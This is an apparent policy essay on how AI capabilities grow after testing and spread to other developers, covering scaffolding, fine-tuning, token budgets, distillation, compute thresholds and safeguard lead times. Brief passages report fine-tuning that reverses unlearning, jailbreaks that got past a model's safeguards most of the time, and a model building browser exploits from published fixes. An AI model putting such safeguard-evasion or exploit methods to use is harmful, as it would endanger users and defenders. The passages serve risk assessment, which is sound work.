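Even a developer that tests every two weeks can be wrong about models it has already released. A test result applies only to the tools, prompts and token budget that the testers chose, and other people can later improve the scaffolding, fine-tune the model, let it use more tokens on each task or run many copies together. OpenAI allows for this in finding that Astra meets the Critical threshold for hacking, because it describes what the model can do "with the right tools and access".

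### An early estimate in units of training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure all such gains on one scale. They defined the "compute-equivalent gain" from an improvement, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, as *C*′/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train the model and *C*′ is the training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score.

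Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. On tests of facts and arithmetic, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools, beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some techniques did not raise the cost of running the model, while others multiplied it by 100.

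Anthropic's first policy, from the same year, aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, so a single technique with a gain of 20 would have more than used it up. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because many of the techniques helped only with particular tasks. One fine-tuning method had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests. A gain that large can just mean that extra training compute does little for the task. Davidson and colleagues also took their figures from other researchers, who may have favoured benchmarks that made their techniques look good.

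The unit also doesn't work for long tasks that need tools. If a model without added tools can't browse the web, no amount of pretraining will make it match one that can. Recent studies therefore mostly report scores with and without the improvement.

### Scaffolding and tools

*StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold that researchers developed automatically with GPT-5.4 and then used unchanged with other models. These are the scores on ITBench, a set of IT operations tasks:

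| Model | Original set-up | With the new scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.6% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.8% | 78.7% |

With the new scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini went from well behind GPT-5.5 to slightly ahead of it. A developer that skipped testing the small model because the large one had scored safely low would have made a mistake. The gains were smaller, 11 to 21 points, on another benchmark of office work. A scaffold developed for office work might also do little for hacking or biology.

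Other studies have found differences of a similar size. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison of three scaffolds in which the same model's score varied by up to 28 points, and another in which the ranking of models reversed when the scaffold changed. A deliberately narrow scaffold has sometimes done better on software tasks than more elaborate ones, so testers can't solve this problem by always using the most elaborate scaffold.

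The best scaffold for a task may be one the model writes while working on it. In *BOXBOX* (2026), agents had four hours to make programs run faster. Agents with a fixed scaffold achieved a 1.44x speedup. Agents that could rewrite their scaffold as they worked achieved 1.70x and cost less to run ($16 on average instead of $23). Optimizing the scaffold in advance gave only 1.28x, which was worse than leaving it unchanged.

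Researchers have begun to measure how well models improve scaffolds for other models (*HarnessOpt-Bench*, 2026; *AI4AI at Test-Time*, 2026). If models become good at this, each new release could make older models more capable, including ones that have already passed their safety tests.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it takes little enough compute that many people other than the developer can do it. In one case Davidson and colleagues describe, models wrote their own programming puzzles, attempted them, and were then trained on the solutions that ran correctly. This used about 0.04% of the original training compute, yet it improved the smallest model more than increasing its training compute 22-fold would have.

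In a more recent example, *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to edit its own scaffold while solving problems. On a text-sorting task, the model did about as well as a rival method that needs a frontier model to design the scaffold. Both examples are narrow. Developers' own post-training has much broader effects. For instance, o3 far outscored GPT-4o despite having almost the same pretraining loss.

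Fine-tuning can also restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove, which matters even more for safety. Some developers use "unlearning", training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed it. The model would have appeared harmless in a test before the fine-tuning. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data seems harder to undo, presumably because the model then has less to recover.

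### A larger token budget

The best measurements of the effect of a larger token limit come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the leading models' time horizon for hacking from about 2 hours to about 14, at an 80% success rate. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated with the smaller limit.

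The institute also found that newer models benefit more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with the larger token limit. Capability that seemed to double every five months would actually be doubling about every three. A developer that tests with a low token limit therefore underestimates both *u*, the capability that its tests miss, and *g*, the rate of growth, in the margin formula.

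A low token limit hinders long tasks most because they need more tokens. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones, its 20-hour network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds outside hacking. It let six models use far more inference compute than usual and submit answers repeatedly. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model continued from a summary.

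| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The software benchmark already had a generous budget. The medical one did not, but its scores levelled off anyway.

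McFadyen and colleagues check whether a budget was large enough by measuring how steeply the score is still rising at the limit. If *y*(*B*) is the score with *B* tokens, the slope is

*k* = (*y*(*B*) − *y*(*B*/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points for a tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million has a slope of about 10. A slope below 1 counts as levelling off. On AISI's short hacking tasks, none of the ten models had levelled off at 50 million tokens, so even those scores understate the models' full ability.

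Extra tokens seem to help most when a model gets feedback on whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when the testers told the model whether each one was right, but only 9 points when they didn't. Hackers can see whether an exploit worked, while someone following a model's advice in a laboratory might wait weeks to learn that a step had failed. Larger token budgets therefore probably raise the risk faster in hacking than in biology, though better scaffolding could still help in both.

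The effect of a larger budget on hacking performance varies. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on its two cyber ranges rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, with no plateau. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger budget gave one model almost no improvement on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. A larger budget may not help a model that lacks the necessary skills, which is apparently why Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early on The Last Ones.

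*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence. More spending raised success rates unevenly on Cybench but brought no meaningful gain on a test of investigating break-ins. If that pattern held generally, falling prices would help attackers more than defenders, but two benchmarks are not enough to show that it does.

### Many copies working together

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents formalized the theorem again two months later, in 28.7 hours and with a third of the tokens.

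It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from having more agents. The second team ran on a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof. But it had no researcher directing it and no specialised software for managing the proof, which the first team had needed. Claude's earliest attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The second time, Anthropic gave the agents a shared database and had one agent lead 999 helpers.

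Anthropic's experience suggests that coordination still limits what large teams of agents can do. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy. A computer-checked proof is easy to divide into clear requests, and each piece is easy to check, but many other projects are harder to divide or check.

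The largest such effort is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, reached the answer 88 hours after the first one started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens.

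That is 2,600 times the 50 million tokens AISI allowed for each hacking task. The real gap is wider because AISI's limit includes the tokens a model reads, while OpenAI's figure covers only those its agents wrote.

Yet the average agent wrote only about 13 million tokens, well within a normal test budget. Testing one agent with that budget would have shown what it could do alone, but not what thousands could do by building on one another's results. Testers also couldn't have run one agent long enough to do the same amount of work, because ten thousand agents running for 88 hours add up to about 100 years of agent time.

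OpenAI's staff also helped the agents a good deal. They moved agents from other problems to this one and showed them a solution to a related problem, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours. They used another AI tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. Partway through, they switched the agents to a version of the model with more training. A test on the first day would therefore have measured a weaker model than the one that finished the proof.

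Few outsiders could afford this. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens generated across the several problems in the wider effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. A government or the developer could easily pay that, and the developer can also run the model before outsiders have access to it.

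### How falling prices raise the risk

Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks when it can use a million tokens on each, and every tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points. With *B* tokens per task, its success rate in per cent is

20 + 10 log₁₀(*B*/1,000,000)

A billion tokens is three tenfold increases from a million, so the success rate rises to 50%. At $10 per million tokens, each attempt costs $10,000. If prices fall tenfold a year, the same attempt costs $100 two years later.

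| Tokens per task | Success rate | Cost now | Cost in one year | Cost in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 10 million | 30% | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 100 million | 40% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 1 billion | 50% | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |

Someone who can spend $100 on each task succeeds 30% of the time now and will succeed 50% of the time in two years with the same model.

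A billion tokens is a large but realistic amount. AISI notes that a recent model used up to that many to rebuild existing software from scratch, which would have taken an engineer weeks. The starting price is also realistic, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and agents usually use far more input tokens than output tokens.

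The example assumes that prices fall tenfold a year. If they fell threefold a year, the price of the $10,000 attempt would take a little over four years to fall to $100. The example also assumes that the model fails mainly because tasks are too long for its budget. If it failed by chance, an attacker could make four cheap attempts for $40 and succeed 59% of the time.

### Testing for gains that come later

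Testers can try to find the gains before attackers do by using the best scaffolding available, fine-tuning the model and giving it a large token budget. Davidson and colleagues recommended testing with the best available techniques in 2023, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, also recommends large token budgets. But the cost soon becomes a problem. McFadyen and colleagues' data cover 71 short hacking tasks with five attempts at each. With a billion tokens per attempt, at the price in the example, testing one model this way would cost about $3.5 million.

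AISI hopes to avoid much of that expense by finding the smallest budget at which a model stops solving new tasks, and by using cheaper runs to forecast the results of expensive ones. A company could also choose the budget based on who it is worried about. At $10 per million tokens, the $50,000 available to Karnofsky's amateur weapon-builder would buy at most 5 billion tokens now and 50 billion after a tenfold fall in price. A framework that stated its test budget in dollars would automatically require larger tests as tokens got cheaper.

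Even thorough testers can't use a scaffold that nobody has written yet, so Davidson and colleagues advised developers to treat any measured ability as a minimum and to allow a safety margin for later improvements.

Testers can calculate such a margin for cheaper tokens fairly easily. If they use a budget of *B*₁ and expect attackers to be able to afford *B*₂ before the next test, they should add *k* log₁₀(*B*₂/*B*₁) points to the score. In the example, they should add 10 points for a tenfold fall in price, so a company worried about a 50% success rate should act at 40%. The measured slope *k* gives testers a starting point, though it may change at larger budgets.

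A margin for better scaffolding is harder to set. On ITBench, one new scaffold raised scores by 28 to 46 percentage points. A 46-point margin would mean treating a model that scores 34% as if it might soon score 80%. A company might accept that as a reason to start preparing safeguards, but probably not as a reason to withhold a profitable model.

Scheduled retesting can detect improvements that the margin didn't allow for. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model's own capabilities haven't changed, so a company should also retest when a much better scaffold appears. The work grows with the number of models available, and a company that releases a model every four months and keeps each one available for two years has six to retest.

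### Why released weights need a wider margin

Retesting is useful only if the developer can act on the results. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add classifiers, turn off access to tools or fine-tuning, limit how many tokens an account can use, or withdraw the model. It can also look for users who run thousands of copies at once or use a billion tokens on one task, though an attacker could try to hide this by using many accounts.

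Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't do any of this. Anyone can keep a copy, remove its safeguards and improve it without the developer's knowledge. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, whose weights are public, went from 26% to 70% on ITBench with a scaffold that researchers had developed for another company's model. If that skill had been dangerous, Alibaba couldn't have recalled the weights.

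A developer that releases a model's weights therefore needs a margin that covers every improvement people might make for as long as the model remains useful to them. If the capability threshold is a 50% success rate for the attacker with $100 per task, a developer that serves the model without releasing its weights can test it now with 10 million tokens per task, measure 30%, and make it available. It can then retest each year with the larger number of tokens that $100 buys, and restrict access before the rate reaches 50%. A developer that plans to release the weights has to test now with a billion tokens per task to allow for two years of price falls, and would find that the model reaches the threshold. It would also have to allow for better scaffolding and fine-tuning, and for price falls after the second year.

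A developer can reduce the uncertainty by serving a model for several months before releasing its weights. Outside users will find some of the improvements while the developer can still restrict access. Waiting doesn't protect against later falls in price, however.

Theft of a model's weights is as irreversible as a deliberate release. A company that keeps its weights private should therefore base its security on what a stolen copy might be able to do years later, even if the model is well below the threshold today.

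## How cheaper training spreads capabilities to developers bound by no commitment

A company that protects its weights perfectly still can't stop other developers from training a model with the same dangerous ability. A capability trigger binds only the company that adopted it. None of the twelve companies with frameworks in METR's December 2025 count was Chinese, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download.

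Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training a model with a given capability from scratch. Researchers publish their methods or take them to a new employer. A developer that is behind can also train its model on the outputs of a leading model, and it needs no training run if the leading developer releases the weights or somebody steals them.

### Why leaders usually meet a danger first

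Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the economics with two functions. If a developer spends *i* dollars on training compute, *f*ₕ(*i*) is the number of operations the money buys, and *f*ₐ gives the performance that current algorithms get out of those operations. The model's performance is then

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the "access effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the "performance effect").

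Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The largest spender reaches that level first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford to reach it. By then the largest spender has gone well beyond it and may have encountered another dangerous ability. In practice, leading developers have also lengthened their lead by raising their spending faster than everyone else and by no longer publishing their best methods.

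This is mostly good news for safety commitments. If a few companies encounter most dangers first, test carefully and share what they find, everyone else is warned. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period". During this period, defenders can use the leader's stronger model, for example to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models.

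The notice is useless if the leading developer doesn't know what its model can do, and some abilities become apparent only after release. Specialised models are another exception. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A university laboratory could build a dangerous biological tool on that scale before any frontier developer had one, and no frontier safety framework would apply to it.

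The leader's advantage also shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, because extra compute does little except let the leader run more copies of the model. In some fields, a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

### How fast the cost falls

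If the cost of training a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall from *C*₀ to *C*₁ is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*₁) / ln *r*

A capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in about 4.2 years if the cost falls threefold a year, or in two years if it falls tenfold a year.

The real rate is probably between those two. The research summary *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)* gives an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold saving each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of chip performance per dollar about every two years, which cuts costs by a further factor of 1.4 each year. Together, the two reduce the cost of a given performance about fourfold each year, with a range of about 2.6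 to 7.5.

| Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion to $100 million | $1 billion to $10 million | $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 7.5-fold | 1.1 years | 2.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

The algorithmic part of this estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) objects that earlier studies inferred progress from scaling laws without measuring what particular innovations contributed or checking whether an innovation saves as much compute in a small training run as in a large one.

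The second omission matters here because followers usually have less compute. According to *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, 91% of the gains, when extrapolated to the 2025 frontier, come from the transformer architecture and the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing model size against data, and these gains depend on scale, so a small developer would benefit less. Patel and Han's experiments with small models are consistent with this. If their gains from data and from model design multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year, which is close to the bottom of the range.

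### Copying and distillation

Cheaper training alone does not explain how closely followers trail the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If training costs fall fourfold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 20 months to match the leader's current model, but the best open-weight models take roughly three to seven months.

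Copying ideas explains part of the difference. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with much less compute. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, while a speculative estimate for o1 is ten times that. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold gap in compute, because leaders copy from followers too. Even a follower that knew the whole recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

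Distillation probably helps more, and it doesn't require much output from the leading model. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens.

The compute saved by distillation varies widely between benchmarks. When researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the compute needed for a given score fell several-fold on graduate-level science questions and by orders of magnitude on a mathematics test. Epoch AI thinks a several-fold saving is possible across a broad range of skills, but calls its evidence patchy.

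A several-fold saving from distillation would explain most of the puzzle. If distillation cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still faces a twofold gap, which a fourfold annual fall in training costs would close in six months. This calculation is rough, but the result is about right.

Smaller distilled models lose more of the original model's capability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Reasoning across many kinds of task also seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to do itself.

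A follower can't distil a model that it can't query, so a developer that holds a model back slows copying as well as keeping the ability from its own users. Nobody seems to have measured this benefit of restraint.

### How far behind the followers are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was 8 points. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a similar lag using a different index. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with a Claude model released 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch.

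Hacking ability seems to take slightly longer to spread. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and says it has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

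These estimates are imprecise. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, one of the open-weight models in its comparison, is 148 to 159 points, wider than the 8-point gap, although errors that affect all models alike would partly cancel out when models are compared. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, but that the lag has ranged from four months to 14. None of these figures is specific to biology.

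The estimates also count from the day the leading model became public, but Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders benefit from that extra time only if the company tells them what it has found.

If followers stay four months behind the frontier as it speeds up, they are speeding up too, and defenders have to deal with more new capability in the same four months. A four-month lag is a gap of 5 points when the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and almost 10 points when it rises by 29.

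### Chips and who can follow

China's largest data centres are much smaller than America's. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the biggest, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips were inside. The site has the computing capacity of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. This is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre (about 3% to 12%, given the uncertainty about Horinger). Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

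The gap also extends to chip production and national supercomputer performance. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%.

However, a developer can also use chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese companies have remote access this year to foreign cloud computing equal to about a million H100s. That is twelve times Horinger's capacity. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, describes how Washington and American AI companies moved in November to cut off rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation all at once. If these measures work, the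 lag should grow, but it is too early for any of the estimates above to show the effect.

A company could train a very capable model using Horinger alone. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each H100-equivalent can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the training run achieves 40% of that, the whole site could do the same amount of work in about 24 days, or 53 days at the low end of the capacity estimate. Huawei's chips might be less efficient than this assumes, and a company also needs compute for experiments and for serving customers. The chip shortage therefore makes it hard for Chinese companies to lead, but it doesn't stop them from following a few months behind.

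### What this does to compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have used training compute to decide which models need oversight, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's S.B. 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. The confidence interval above gives a range of 17 to 47 months. Cheaper chips don't affect these figures, since the law counts operations, not dollars. A threshold that only just covers the first dangerous model will therefore miss later, equally dangerous models that need less compute.

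This has already happened to the European threshold. The figures are Epoch AI's:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking (open weights) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open weights) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
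| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 but used a fifth of the compute, which puts it below the compute threshold that GPT-4 exceeds. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 five months later with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. Distillation makes such comparisons less reliable, because a count of the student model's training compute leaves out the compute that the teacher model's developer used.

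Much smaller models may also be dangerous. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on cheap hardware. It found that the harmful campaigns it studied needed only modest compute, and concluded that this complicates risk rules built around large training runs.

Pilz and colleagues reasonably defend compute thresholds on the grounds that overseeing the largest spenders covers the companies most likely to meet a new danger first. For that purpose, a fixed threshold can work for years. But most of this year's Claude models fall below 10²⁶ operations, and if Anthropic's chief architect counts operations the way S.B. 53 does, the law's definition of a frontier model misses most of a leading company's releases. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, which would cover more and more harmless models, or they could base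 it on what a model can do and accept the problems of testing.

### What one company's restraint is worth

Epoch AI gives a general score of 143.4 to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 with extra safeguards against biological weapons. Two months later, Alibaba released the weights of the Qwen3 model in the table above, which scored 145.8. The scores' uncertainty ranges overlap, and a general score is weak evidence of biological skill. But if Qwen3's biological skills matched its general ones, Anthropic's safeguards kept that level of ability from malicious users for only about two months.

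Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April, is a better-documented case. Less than six months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyber exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities.

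GLM-5.3 came out in August. If Barry counts its 6-to-7-month lag from then, it matched the closed models of January or February and was still somewhat less capable than Mythos Preview. The delay was still long enough to be useful, since defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause partly because of this kind of diffusion. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) describes a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

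Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the same reasoning and the two conditional promises to delay. When Anthropic is clearly in the lead, the delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes the lead is significant. When every competitor has strong safeguards, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches their level of protection. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic commits to making a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

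The promises to delay apply only above the threshold for automated AI research, so neither would have required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. They also depend on "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a similar model, which a company can rarely get when competitors keep their best models private for months.

Anthropic can also justify going ahead by arguing that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. If it makes that argument when the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

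These requirements should discourage careless use of the argument, but any company can make it. Three companies with equally dangerous models could each correctly point out that pausing would leave the other two models available, and then none would pause. To address this, Anthropic says outside bodies, preferably governments, should judge the safety of all leading developers.

### Using the lag to prepare

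Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 that governments should treat the months before an ability becomes cheap and widespread as an "adaptation buffer" in which to make society harder to attack. She prefers this to trying to keep the ability from everyone, which requires increasingly intrusive controls as its cost falls. AISI similarly describes the open-weight lag as advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections.

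On this view, a company's restraint can be valuable even if it lasts only five months, as long as defenders have the model, or at least the test results, during that time. Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring leading developers to share information with governments, which could then contract the developers to build defensive tools. Where AI can't strengthen defences enough, governments can control other things an attacker needs, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

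The main objection is that some defences take longer than the lag. Let *H* be the time between the leader's discovery of an ability and its public release of the model, *L* the lag from that release until an unprotected model can do the same, and *D* the time defenders need. If the leader tells them at once, they are ready when

*D* ≤ *H* + *L*

Two months of private testing plus a five-month lag give defenders seven months. That is enough time for a software company to fix a known flaw, but a government would have trouble passing a DNA screening law and getting every supplier to comply.

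Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that compromised six recent versions of the browser. Such an attack cost about $1,000 in compute and could read files and steal saved passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. So when defenders use a strong model to find and fix thousands of flaws, each published fix can also help attackers until users install it. Mozilla could reduce the danger by sending out updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment may not be able to install them for months.

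Work on slow defences therefore has to start before the leading model becomes dangerous. If a defence takes 18 months to put in place and the buffer lasts 7 months, work has to begin 11 months before any model crosses the threshold. A developer's warning level could give defenders that notice, but only if the developer tells them when a model reaches it.

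## Whether safeguards can be ready in time

Developers need their own safeguards, and the running example allows twelve months to build them. Real safeguards have taken anywhere from a few days to longer than anyone can estimate to build.

| Safeguard | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a newly found way around a filter | Anthropic's aim since May 2025 | Days to weeks |
| Isolation and monitoring of a company's own AI work | OpenAI, August 2026 | Three weeks from the finding to the restart of a large training run |
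| Filters against misuse for biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | About three months from the warning, at least seven from the start of work |
| Protection of weights against criminals and terrorists | Anthropic, May 2025 | 20 months from the first promise |
| Protection of weights against the most capable states | No company has managed it | Probably years |
| Strong evidence that a highly capable model is safe to rely on | No company has it | Unknown |

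Suppose capability doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months, takes a month to decide, and continues development meanwhile. A safeguard that takes three months to prepare then needs a margin of about 5.7-fold between the trigger and the dangerous level of capability, and one that takes two years needs about 215-fold. If the danger begins when models can do 160-hour tasks, the trigger for the two-year safeguard has to be set at about 45-minute tasks.

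### Anthropic's protections of May 2025

Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). They cover models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The warning came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that this model was safely below the threshold but did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to apply the new safeguards to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need. It launched Claude Opus 4 with them on 22 May, about three months after 3.7 Sonnet, still without knowing whether the model required them. Under Anthropic's policy, that uncertainty was enough reason to use the safeguards, as its *Activating ASL3 protections*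 sets out.

In October 2024, Anthropic said teams were already building the filters, so the work took at least seven months. A company that waited for a result like 3.7 Sonnet's before starting would probably have finished too late.

The main filters are classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups (prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous uses, and clearly harmless) and generated artificial examples of each. It concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. Making a weapon takes many steps over a long time, so extracting a single fact helps little compared with a universal jailbreak, which lets someone keep getting answers.

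Much of the work was organisational. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says engineers had to fit the filters into live products, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and outside companies that serve Claude had to run the same filters. He thinks Anthropic would not have managed this without its policy, though he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

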